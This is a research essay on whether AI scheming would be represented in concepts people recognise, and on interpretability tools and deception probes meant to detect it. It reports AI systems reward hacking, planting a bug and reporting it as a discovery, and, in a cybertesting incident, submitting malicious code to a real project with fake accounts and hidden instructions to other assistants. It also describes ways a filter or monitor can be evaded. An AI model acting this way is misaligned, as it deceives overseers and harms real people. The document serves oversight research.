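The J-lens has no verbalizer that could invent things. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) starts from the question of how a small change to an activation at layer ℓ affects the final-layer activations at that token and later ones.

For small nudges, the answer is a table of numbers called a Jacobian. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final activation changes with one number in the earlier activation. The table differs from one context to the next, so the team averages it over 1,000 passages, all positions t in each, and all positions t′ from t onward:

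J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average is meant to keep what an activation generally disposes the model to say and to drop what it happens to do in one passage. To read an activation h, they compute

softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Here J_ℓ h estimates what h contributes to the final layer, and norm rescales that estimate. W_U is the table the model uses to turn a final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The tokens with the highest numbers are the readout.

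When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", its middle-layer activations translate to "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each token has its own direction in the activations, so the researchers could also replace the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction without changing anything else. The model then answered 6 instead of 8.

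### A small part with a large effect

Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for activations made by combining a few of these word directions, usually no more than 25. To find out whether this part of a concept's representation does anything special, they recorded the model's activation after asking it to talk about each of many concepts. From each activation they subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, then split what remained into a J-space part and the rest. The J-space part held a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the variance.

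They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and swapped its representation of that sport for that of another. Swapping only the J-space part brought the new sport into the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 5 percent, even though the team had scaled both changes to the same size. When they swapped the rest but held the relevant word directions at their original values, the rate fell to zero.

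The directions were chosen for their effect on words, so their effect on which word the model says is partly built in. The results for reasoning are more surprising. In 90 problems with an unspoken middle step, like the spider problem, swapping the J-space part of that step led the model to the answer that fitted the new step in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the rest led to that answer in 28 percent of trials, or 6 percent when the word directions were held fixed.

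The team also removed the ten strongest word directions at every token, leaving those for words the model was about to produce. When the removal covered the most layers, accuracy on problems with a hidden middle step fell to nearly zero. The model could still write fluent text, classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it became much worse at translating and writing sonnets. Its accuracy on arithmetic problems fell much less if it could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them internally.

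A lot of useful computation evidently happens outside the J-space. When Claude continues a text with a fixed line width, it breaks the lines in about the right place, but no number words appear in the J-lens. Number words do appear when someone asks Claude how long the lines are. Swapping number words in the forties for ones in the sixties then changes its answer from 46 to 65, but doesn't affect where it breaks lines. The model therefore decides where to break lines using a count that the lens can't read as words.

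### What the lens cannot read

The J-lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it can't directly name a concept that takes more than one. In a scenario about blackmail, for example, it shows "black". The reader has to notice that "prompt" and "injection" belong together. A list such as "spider, legs, eight" also doesn't show how the parts relate.

In about the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or contain such content in a form the lens can't decode. A separate experiment suggests that the model's own processing changes at that depth. When they fed the model a blend of two country names, the early layers kept the blend, while later ones settled on one country. The switch became sharp at about the layer where readable words first appear.

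Even in the readable layers, the researchers couldn't make sense of some of the word lists. They name three possible causes: noise in the averaging, concepts without a single-token name, and "genuine content we are failing to recognize". The third is the worry about alien concepts, and the paper doesn't estimate how often it is the cause.

Some of these gaps can be closed. The team built directions for about 12,700 common words, including long ones, by averaging the model's activations just before each word would come next. With these they could read "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" directly. Replacing the "Tchaikovsky" direction with the "Beethoven" one changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German. Swapping the J-lens directions for the first fragments of the two names did not produce this change.

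They also trained a model to describe an activation in short phrases, as an NLA does, but froze the reconstructor beforehand. A frozen reconstructor can't learn a private code, so swapping "reviewers" and "soup" would now lower the score. The drawback is that the score is much lower overall, with 31 percent of the variance explained, though on a somewhat different measure. The descriptions are also still limited to human language.

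### What each tool would show if an alien concept were active

Suppose feature 4,117, the coding agent's unexplained feature, really is an alien concept, and inspectors run an NLA on an activation in which it is strong. The NLA's warm start consisted of summaries in human terms, so it will probably write about file permissions and a careful administrator, much as it would without the feature. It will not write "unknown concept". It may, however, have learned to write "administrator" when the feature is present and "engineer" when it isn't. The reconstructor could use that difference, but inspectors would see both as ordinary descriptions of someone managing files.

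Inspectors could test whether an NLA's descriptions reflect a feature by removing the feature from the activation and running the NLA again. If the descriptions never change, they don't reflect the feature. If one word changes consistently, that word carries information about the feature, whatever it appears to mean. But they would first have to find the feature by some other method.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the related possibility that some information in activations may be "unverbalizable". Their example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. A model may be unable to say what its trigger is, even though other methods can detect it in the activations. They call the concern speculative and report no sign of it in audits so far. This is only mildly reassuring, because auditors reading the descriptions would not notice what was left out.

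The J-lens also returns a list of words for any activation, because softmax gives every token a score. For a direction with no matching word, the scores would be nearly level and the top words more or less random. Most features give this kind of result. When Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the features of a sparse autoencoder, at most about 15 percent in any layer pointed clearly to a few words and did more than produce the next word. Many of the others tracked routine details, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. Nearly level scores are therefore far too common to be a useful warning of an alien concept.

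The averaging can also hide a feature that matters only in rare contexts. Suppose feature 4,117 has an effect of 5 on a word's score in one context out of 1,000, the one where the agent acts, and no effect in the rest. Its average effect is 0.005. A feature with a constant effect of 0.5 would look 100 times as strong, although it has only a tenth of the effect when the agent acts.

### Unexplained variance and unexplained danger

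Variance measures how much activations vary, not how much that variation affects what the model does. So when an NLA explains 70 percent of the variance, the other 30 percent can't be read as the share of the model's thinking that remains hidden. The same is true of the 94 percent of a concept that lies outside a J-space. In the swapping experiments, the 6 percent inside the J-space affected the model's behavior far more than the rest did.

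Most of what lies outside the J-space also seems harmless and fairly easy to label, like the page numbers. In the Qwen 3.6 experiment, about 95 percent of the improvement in reconstruction during training came from outside the J-space, so a rising reconstruction score may largely reflect better descriptions of such routine content.

An important variable can also be missing when the unexplained share is small. Suppose a variable is active on one token in 10,000 and, when active, shifts the activation by as much as activations typically differ from their mean. It contributes about 0.01 percent of the variance, so an NLA that missed it completely would see its score fall from 70 percent to 69.99 percent at worst. Inspectors could not tell from the score that the variable was missing, even if it determined when the agent deleted a log.

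### Two readings of the J-lens results

The results may mean that flexible reasoning in language models relies on concepts that have names. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this is because a model can act only by producing tokens, which makes it convenient to hold intermediate results in a form close to words. Later layers also amplify the word directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, as one would expect if many parts of the network read them. This would weaken premise 1, at least for schemes that a model has to work out on the spot. Routine behavior could still bypass the words, as the line breaks do.

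The tool may instead find only named concepts because it consists of one direction for each name. The experiments used sports, countries and spiders, and judged success by words. They show that when a concept has a name, the part tied to the name accounts for most of the effect, but they can't show what a model does with a concept that has no name. The paper allows for this explanation too, and concedes that its account may be incomplete.

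The long words support the second reading. On the J-lens alone, "Tchaikovsky" would have seemed to play no part in the model's reasoning, but the lens had no good direction for it. Numbers are more puzzling. Gurnee and colleagues tried swapping one item for another in questions about countries, months, animals and small numbers. At normal strength, the swap gave the expected answer in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none of 48 for numbers. Perhaps the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or perhaps its idea of "seven" doesn't match the direction for the word. The team can't tell which, even for a concept as familiar as a small number.

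The ablation result makes the first reading likely for much of the reasoning that current models do, because otherwise removing a few word directions probably wouldn't have disrupted it so badly. There could still be exceptions, and a scheme might need only one. A better test would train a model on puzzles whose hidden middle step is a property with no name, and ask several different questions about each puzzle so that the model couldn't rely on a fixed routine. If the model still did well with the word directions removed, flexible reasoning would not need nameable concepts.

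## Whether scheming would be represented in terms people recognize

Premise 1 is about the concepts a model would use to scheme, but most of the evidence so far is about a model's concepts in general. The concepts it would use to scheme could well be more familiar to people than the rest, because a scheme against overseers is a plan about people.

### What a deceiver has to represent

Deception works by influencing what the victim believes. Deleting a log helps the coding agent only if the reviewer would have drawn a damaging conclusion from it and won't draw a worse one if the log is missing. Suppose the agent deletes logs that someone will read, ignores logs that nobody reads, and edits a log when a missing file would look suspicious. It can hardly do all this without some information about what the reviewer will see, believe and suspect, and every inspector has those concepts.

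Language models seem to acquire the concepts people use to describe scheming before anyone trains them as assistants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) quotes a short story from a base model, which has only learned to predict text. In the story, Linda wants a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself and writes a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues point out that a model writing this story has to keep track of what Linda and David believe, want and intend. David's plan is a small scheme, and the model probably needed something like the concepts of a secret and a rival to write it.

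However, cuckoos deceive other birds without any idea of what those birds believe. A cuckoo's egg looks like the eggs already in the nest, and the host raises the chick as its own. This resemblance evolved over many generations because hosts threw out the eggs that looked wrong. Training could produce deception in the same way. If graders reward answers that look finished, a model may acquire a habit of making unfinished work look finished, even if nothing inside it represents the graders.

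Such a habit would probably fail in unfamiliar situations. So the argument from beliefs is strong for a scheme that a model has to work out on the spot, though weak for one that training has drilled into it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* says that a well-practiced misaligned behavior might not show up in the J-lens either, just as Claude's line breaks don't.

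In an intermediate case, an agent could learn that certain files lead to interruptions and avoid leaving them, without representing anyone's reasons for interrupting it. If its predictions were good enough, it would act just like an agent that understood what reviewers think.

### Deception assembled from innocent steps

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares has built a story around this possibility, which Soares calls deep deceptiveness. An AI is designing a bacterium with a diamond-like shell, and it sends experiments to a laboratory that people run. Its developers have trained it against deception, so it has acquired an internal filter that stops any thought resembling a plan to deceive. The story then goes roughly as follows:

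1. The AI prepares a longer set of instructions than it has ever sent and checks them for possible problems.
2. It notices that long instructions bring long delays. These occur because the operators stop to read the instructions, and they sometimes throw them out. The AI has no memory of the rejections, so it extrapolates from the delays and estimates a chance of more than 1 percent that the laboratory will lock up for 200 years.
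3. It looks for what causes the delays and finds that length, novelty and something about the operators all matter. Its next thoughts would be about avoiding the operators' review, and the filter stops them.
4. A monitoring process sees only that some work has stalled. It tries a method that has served well in strategy games and network routing, which is to redraw the problem as a graph, a set of points joined by weighted links, and search for a route to the goal.
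5. The search finds one: wait for a particular weekday, and send a dozen or so small requests first.

The filter has never had to work on graphs, so it doesn't react. Training it to react might damage the AI's ability to play games or route traffic.

The first three steps are ordinary troubleshooting, so an inspector would be right to see nothing wrong in them. The inspector needs the concept at step 4, where the graph represents operators as points and their tendency to check the AI's work as weights. Suppose a review takes 40 hours. Monday's operator reviews 90 percent of long messages, and Thursday's reviews 20 percent, or 5 percent after a run of small requests. The expected delays are then 36, 8 and 2 hours, and the search picks the 2-hour option. An inspector who knows that these numbers measure scrutiny will see that the AI is picking the moment when nobody is likely to look. Without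 that knowledge, the inspector will think that the AI is scheduling its work.

The inspector therefore needs an ordinary concept, "how carefully this person checks". The story gives little support to premise 1 as it stands, since only the format is alien. Inspectors could test this reading by raising the figure for Thursday's operator and watching whether the plan moved to another day, but they would first have to suspect that the graph was about operators.

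Soares also claims, more troublingly for inspectors, that deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts. If misleading the operators would help an AI reach its local goals, and the AI is a good general problem-solver, it will tend to find some way to get that benefit, whichever thoughts its developers have blocked. Even if inspectors could name every feature in the network, they might then find no "deception" feature because none exists.

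Soares concedes that the details of the story are unlikely and expects the thoughts of real systems to be stranger. One early reader asked why the AI would use a graph rather than something more mundane. The question is fair for current language models, because they do much of their planning in words, and it is hard to write down a plan to wait for a day with fewer checks without revealing it.

### One label for several variables

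Researchers introduced the terms "scheming" and "evaluation awareness" for their own purposes, and a model need not have a single variable for either. Evaluation awareness means that a model recognizes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for it in Claude Opus 4.6 by grading an NLA's descriptions of the model's activations. One description graded as showing awareness mentioned a safety evaluation, while another mentioned only that a task fitted the format of SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming problems. Recognizing a programming benchmark is different from suspecting a test of honesty, and only the suspicion would give a schemer a reason to behave well.

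In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined models' written reasoning in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. They recorded separately whether the reasoning treated internet services as simulated, tool output as fabricated, or the whole exercise as a test of alignment. In 89 percent of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 24 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's, the reasoning included a statement that the tool results were fabricated.

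In 2 percent of runs, Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it named alignment testing 45 percent of the time. Researchers can therefore get different answers even to a question as narrow as whether a model suspects an alignment test, depending on whether they count what it brings up unprompted or what it can work out when asked.

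The broad term "evaluation awareness" still seems to correspond to something inside the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the difference between a model's activations when a prompt said the model was being tested and when a matched prompt did not. Adding this difference to Opus 4.6's activations increased the evaluation awareness in the NLA's output on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it reduced that awareness. But a single direction like this one can combine several variables. If a model had separate variables for "exam question", "fake target" and "someone is checking whether I'm honest", adding an equal mix of them would change all three, and inspectors wouldn't know which one had changed the behavior.

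A blend of familiar parts is not an alien concept, but inspectors could still look for a "scheming" variable and find nothing. The model could have readable variables for its goal, the reviewer and the missing log, and the scheme would be in how it combined them.

### A human-like character, or an actor behind it

Whether people would recognize a model's misbehavior also depends on what in the model produces it. According to the persona selection model that Marks and colleagues describe, a language model first learns to simulate many characters, from real people to fictional robots. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the finished system behaves.

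This model accounts for a surprising result called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues suggest that training adjusts the model's picture of who is speaking. In the form of Bayes' rule,

P(character | code) ∝ P(code | character) × P(character)

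Suppose the model initially assigns a 90 percent probability to the Assistant being competent and ethical, 9 percent to it being careless and 1 percent to it being malicious. Suppose also that these three characters would write code with a security hole 0.1, 5 and 50 percent of the time, respectively. After one such example, the probabilities become about 9, 43 and 48 percent, making malice the most likely explanation instead of the least. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters might have complied equally often, and the probabilities would not have changed. Consistent with this, researchers have found that adding such a request to the training prompts prevents the broad misalignment.

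The rival picture is the "shoggoth", named after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. On this view, the underlying language model is itself an agent and plays the Assistant for its own inscrutable reasons. Marks and colleagues place this view at one end of a range; at the other end, the language model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own.

If the character accounts for everything the assistant does, its misbehavior should involve the same features the model uses to represent dishonest people in novels and news reports. Inspectors would already have words for these features, and suppressing them should improve the assistant's conduct. If there is a shoggoth, suppressing them might change how the assistant talks but not what it is working toward, because the structure that selects its important actions would be active whichever character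 the model was playing.

*The Persona Selection Model* cites several findings as evidence that models use the same features to represent traits in people and in the Assistant. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features for secrecy, sarcasm and flattery respond to people who show those traits in ordinary text, and they produce the same traits in the Assistant when researchers add them to its activations. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) relays some early evidence against the "shoggoth", a hidden agent behind the Assistant. Outside conversations between a user and an assistant, models with assistant training behave much like those without it. This evidence is only modest, since a hidden agent might do nothing in settings where it had nothing to gain.

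Neither picture settles premise 1. A shoggoth that plays a human convincingly must know many human concepts and could use them to scheme. A human-like character could also become so much better than people at breaking into computers that it developed concepts no person has. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. In the forum discussion *the persona selection model*, one reader thought it especially important to ask how anyone would notice agency outside the character as reward-based training makes up a larger share of all training.

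A recognizable confession can also mislead. Marks and colleagues wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, a remark about being careful not to reveal a secret goal. The model continued by saying that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. The researchers find it extremely implausible that anything in training had rewarded this goal. An inspector looking for scheming in human terms would have found an apparent case here, but learned nothing about what the model was disposed to do.

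### Models that researchers trained to misbehave

The clearest readings come from model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave to test detection methods. MacDiarmid and colleagues made one that reward hacks, meaning it cheats to get high scores, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem. They first trained it on artificial documents describing ways to cheat at coding, then rewarded it on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat often and became misaligned more broadly. After safety training, it behaved well in chats but not on longer coding jobs.

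The J-lens researchers compared four versions of this model: a baseline without the documents or the coding rewards, one after the documents, one after the coding rewards, and one after the safety training. They gave each version 40 ordinary coding requests and counted how often words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in the lens's top 10 as the response began.

One request was for a function to check credit card numbers, with no test to cheat on. The top words included "code" and "request" in the baseline, and "fake", "secretly", "trick" and "deliberately" in the other three versions. Across the 40 requests, words like these last four were almost absent in the baseline and common in the other versions. The signal was strongest when the researchers forced the response to start with "I" and read the lens at that word. It was weaker when averaged over the first 20 tokens the models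 wrote freely.

Developers gave another model organism a hidden objective. They trained it to believe that reward models, the systems that score answers during training, share 52 biases, and to exploit 47 of them without telling the user. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that reward models score recipes with chocolate higher. When someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23, the J-lens readout at the start of its response included "reward" and "bias". Neither word ever appeared in the lens for a comparison model without the objective.

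Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent audit this model. SAE features helped the auditor find individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. NLA descriptions often supplied that idea, so the auditor could identify the cause even without access to the training data. However, the descriptions didn't help it find significantly more of the individual biases.

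That difference matters more to inspectors than how many features they can name. Someone who had found all 47 habits would have a list of odd preferences, most of them harmless on their own, and could easily miss that the model was gaming its scores. The result also depended on the layer. Text from an NLA trained on activations from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while text from one trained two thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases. An inspector who chose the later layer would have seen the biases but not what connected them.

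### Whether the training documents supplied the words

Both model organisms were trained on English documents about their own misconduct. MacDiarmid's model was trained on descriptions of the cheating, and the other on documents about a fictitious Oxford study that listed the 52 biases. These documents may have given the models names for behavior that they would otherwise have represented in a less readable way.

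The J-lens results make this a serious concern, because the deception words were already common when the model had seen only the documents and had not yet been rewarded for cheating. The coding rewards then strengthened the signal, so the documents don't explain all of it. But the comparison doesn't include a version that received the rewards without the documents. If that version cheated as much and showed as many deception words, the words would evidently accompany cheating even without the documents. If it cheated as much but the lens showed only "code" and "request", the deception words would be mostly due to the documents.

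The NLA's own training text didn't include the Oxford documents, but its two halves started as copies of the misbehaving model, which had been trained on them. So when a description mentions known biases of reward models, some of that information could come from the NLA itself rather than from the activation it is reading. Researchers could check this by starting an NLA from a sister model that wasn't trained on the documents and running it on the same activations.

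However, real models are also trained on text about misconduct, including novels about traitors, news reports about fraud, and by now a good deal of research on reward hacking. A deployed model that cheated on its tests would probably have the word "cheating" available even if nobody had written training documents for it. So the confound weakens the results only a little as evidence about familiar kinds of misconduct, but much more as evidence about a kind that nobody has described, which is the kind premise 1 concerns.

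### Misbehavior without such documents

OpenAI researchers avoided the problem in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training models on examples of bad answers rather than descriptions of misconduct. They compared SAE features before and after this training. The feature that most strongly controlled the resulting misalignment, which they called a "toxic persona", responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better.

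This is close to what the persona selection model predicts. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) adds that the evil persona in such research recurs without anyone prompting for it, so it is more than a temporary role. But a model that openly says it wants to harm people is not scheming, and the persona behind a careful, patient deception might be harder to recognize.

Anthropic's tools have also detected dishonesty in models that nobody had deliberately made dishonest. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software, so it decided to plant one and report it as a discovery. The J-lens showed "panic" and then "fake" before the model had written anything about deceiving anyone. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite being told not to, and labeled its script as containing none. The NLA described the label as a trick to mislead a grader. That description is weaker evidence than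 it looks, because the NLA could have inferred the motive from what the script did.

Words that people associate with scheming can also appear when the model does nothing wrong. In one scenario, an assistant learns from company email that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before Claude Sonnet 4.5 began its reply, the J-lens showed "leverage", "threatening" and "murder". The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs across six versions of the scenario. The words may only show that the model represented an opportunity for blackmail, which a good employee would also notice.

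The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" there. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, the share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs. In most of the others, it still refused on ethical grounds. So a concept with a plain English name, the artificiality of the situation, had helped keep the model from blackmail. This is evidence against premise 1, at least for this kind of decision.

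The main evidence that scheming might not be represented in terms people recognize comes from *The Secret Agenda* (2025). DeLeeuw and colleagues had 38 models play a game that rewarded lying about a hidden role, and the models lied readily. In the models whose SAE features the researchers could inspect, features automatically labeled as related to deception seldom fired during the lies. Steering with more than 100 of these features didn't stop the lying.

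One explanation is that models lie by means of something that people don't recognize as deception. Another is that the labels were wrong about what the features do. Most text about deception describes someone else's lies, as in a crime report or a novel, and there is no reason to expect a feature for that topic to fire when a player says "I'm on your side." The second explanation seems more likely, because labels often describe features badly, but the experiment can't rule out the first. In a separate test on insider trading, patterns across many unlabeled features did distinguish deceptive answers from honest ones, so the information was present even though the labels didn't identify it.

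### The UK AISI incident

An incident in July 2026 shows that recognizable terms may not be enough. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations.

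In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted. Every part of the plan would be familiar to people. A fake account is useful only if the maintainer takes it for a real person, so the model must have had some representation of how maintainers react, as the argument from beliefs predicts.

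Strangely, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. To investigate this, Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the run in a simulation and stopped it just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. Mythos 5 had been working from a summary of its earlier progress, and they edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let Mythos 5 continue or questioned it.

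After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when allowed to continue, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the summary also had a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 often had bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI planted for the exercise because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file, so it was not evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave, and all favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They describe this as motivated reasoning, probably toward completing the task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security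 efforts* also lists motivated reasoning among the causes.

It is hard to say what Mythos 5 believed. Judging by its answers, it could tell that the maintainer was real, but it acted as if the maintainer were not. What it would say if asked had little influence on what it did. In other research, a model's answers and conduct have been linked. The J-lens team trained Claude Haiku 4.5 only on how to answer when interrupted and asked to reflect, and its conduct improved even when nobody interrupted. Most of the improvement disappeared when the team removed the concepts that this training had implanted, such as "honest" and "integrity".

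This is a problem for anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning. A monitor looking for plans to harm real people would have found an explanation of why no real people were involved. The explanation used only familiar concepts, but the obvious interpretation of it was wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's own monitors would probably have missed a similar incident for this reason.

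Järviniemi and colleagues are also cautious about their evidence, because the reasoning and the answers come from the model under investigation and it is unclear how anyone could verify them. Reading the activations might not settle the question either. If the J-lens had shown "simulated" just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, it could have meant that the model had concluded the maintainer was simulated, or only that it was preparing to say so.

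## Detecting a dangerous computation without understanding it

Inspectors may be able to stop an attack like this one without knowing what Mythos 5 believed. An alarm just before the model submitted the malicious code would have been enough, even if nobody knew what had set it off. Such an alarm would count against premise 4, that no method would flag the computation without interpreting it. It might also count against premise 2, that inspectors recognize scheming only by relating a computation to human concepts.

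### Probes trained on known lies

Researchers can train a probe to distinguish a model's lies from its honest answers, using examples of each, without knowing what the resulting direction represents. If the model used an alien concept whenever it lied, the probe could rely on that concept as easily as on a familiar one.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built an influential probe of this type in 2025. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the model processes the same statement of fact twice, once when told to play an honest person and once when told to play a deceptive one. The researchers leave out the last five tokens of the statement, so the probe has to learn from the model's intention rather than from whether the statement ends truthfully.

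*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that the probe scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on new examples of strategic deception. The score is the chance that a probe rates a random deceptive answer above a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. With a threshold that flagged 1 percent of ordinary answers, the probe also seemed to catch at least 96 percent of the deceptive ones. But Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2 percent of the deceptive answers.

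### Lies unlike the training examples

The same kind of probe does much worse on some other lies. Natarajan and colleagues tried it on ten datasets with Google's Gemma 2 9B, and its scores ranged from 0.984 to 0.374. A score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one case, the model played a Boeing spokesperson with instructions to protect the company, and an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX. The probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe responds when the model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie.

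They also trained 2,000 probes in different ways and found that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in performance. Their best all-round probe raised the average score only from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results would have raised it to 0.797, but inspectors can choose this well only if they know what kind of lie to expect, which they presumably wouldn't with an alien scheme.

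One reason for the failures is that a probe may learn to detect something that merely accompanies lying in its training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether published probes had learned to detect obedience to instructions. One test asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets and compared the answers "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, and the exception ranked answers backwards on other tests.

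The team then trained a new probe with examples whose instructions required false answers. It scored 1.000 on the formatting test and 0.976 at separating truths from falsehoods when both followed an instruction to play a character such as a flat-earther. This is progress, but other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4, an older probe passed all of the team's tests for confounds almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 on the character test.

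"I do not know the answer" can be a lie or an honest statement, depending on whether the model knows the answer. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) compared 78 dishonest uses of this sentence by Llama 3.3 70B with 112 honest ones. Its main method used directions in the model's activations, found by having the model play deceptive and honest characters. At the model's middle layer, these directions separated the lies from the honest denials no better than random directions might. Another direction was found by contrasting questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. This direction separated the lies from the honest denials on two of four models, and narrowly on a third.

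### Lies that come from training

These results mostly concern models that lied because a prompt pushed them to. A schemer would more likely have learned to lie during training. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models to hide something. One treated its user as a woman, using feminine forms when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

The scores here are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it lets through. For the probe based on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method, the median fell from 85 percent on prompted lies to 52 percent on the trained liars, where guessing would give 50. The score of another probe, which reads the activation as a model answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 81 to 65 percent. That probe still reached 85 percent when a prompt, rather than training,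 produced the same lie about gender, so training itself seems to have made the lie harder to detect.

A language model judge that read the liars' written reasoning did best, at 82 percent. But the team had kept only responses whose reasoning gave a clear sign of the hidden belief, to make sure the models were really lying. This gave the judge an advantage it might not have with a real schemer.

A failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing. In an experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes fitted only in compliant contexts scored near zero at the final layer, which means they ranked nearly every pair of true and false examples backwards. The activations still distinguished truth from falsehood, but the probes had been fitted on the wrong examples. Probes fitted on a mix of compliant and deceptive contexts scored 1.000, even for a model trained with rewards to answer falsely.

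### Who decides which examples are lies

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence.

Some apparent deception may be a habit. In one experiment, a model was rewarded for favoring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may have just picked up a habit of harsh wording.

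Role-play is just as ambiguous. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played a Secret Service agent hiding a security breach from the president, it described its own posture and pulse as a novelist would, so it may have been writing fiction for a reader who knew it was fiction. A prompt can also change what a model believes. After a prompt told Gemini it was Qwen, a different model, the researchers had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise, so its false statements about itself may have been sincere.

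Smith, Chughtai and Nanda consider several ways around these problems. Researchers could look for any statement that a model believes to be false, but they would have to establish what it believes. They could take labels from written reasoning, but would miss any deception the model doesn't write down. They could implant a known belief by training, but would have to check that the model had adopted it. Smith and his colleagues don't rule out that detectors trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones, but they argue that nobody can test this without clear examples of strategic deception.

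For premise 2, this means that probes still depend on the human concept of deception, but people apply it to the model's conduct when they label the examples and don't have to apply it to the computation. A probe can therefore work even if the computation behind an ordinary lie uses an alien concept. But if people couldn't recognize the conduct as deceptive either, they wouldn't include it in the examples of lies. They might even label it honest, which would train the probe to ignore the scheme.

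The examples must also share an internal feature with the scheme. In a discovered attack in chess, one piece moves aside to open a line for another. A chess program can often play these attacks without any internal feature for them, because it finds each one by searching through the moves anew. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda use this case to show that a pattern in behavior need not have a common internal cause. If deception worked the same way, a probe would have no single direction to find.

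### Outputs produced for unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Christiano proposed in 2022, requires no examples of deception. Inspectors record how a model computes its outputs in cases they trust, then flag any output the model computes differently.

In the vault, the predictor may predict that the camera will show a diamond because one is there or because a thief has left a picture in its place. A detector could flag predictions made for the second reason without anyone translating the predictor's concepts.

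Suppose inspectors record two of the predictor's variables. Unknown to them, one depends on the weight on the pedestal and the other on how much the image looks like a diamond. In trusted recordings the two rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A standard way to measure how unusual a new pair of values x is would be the Mahalanobis distance,

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

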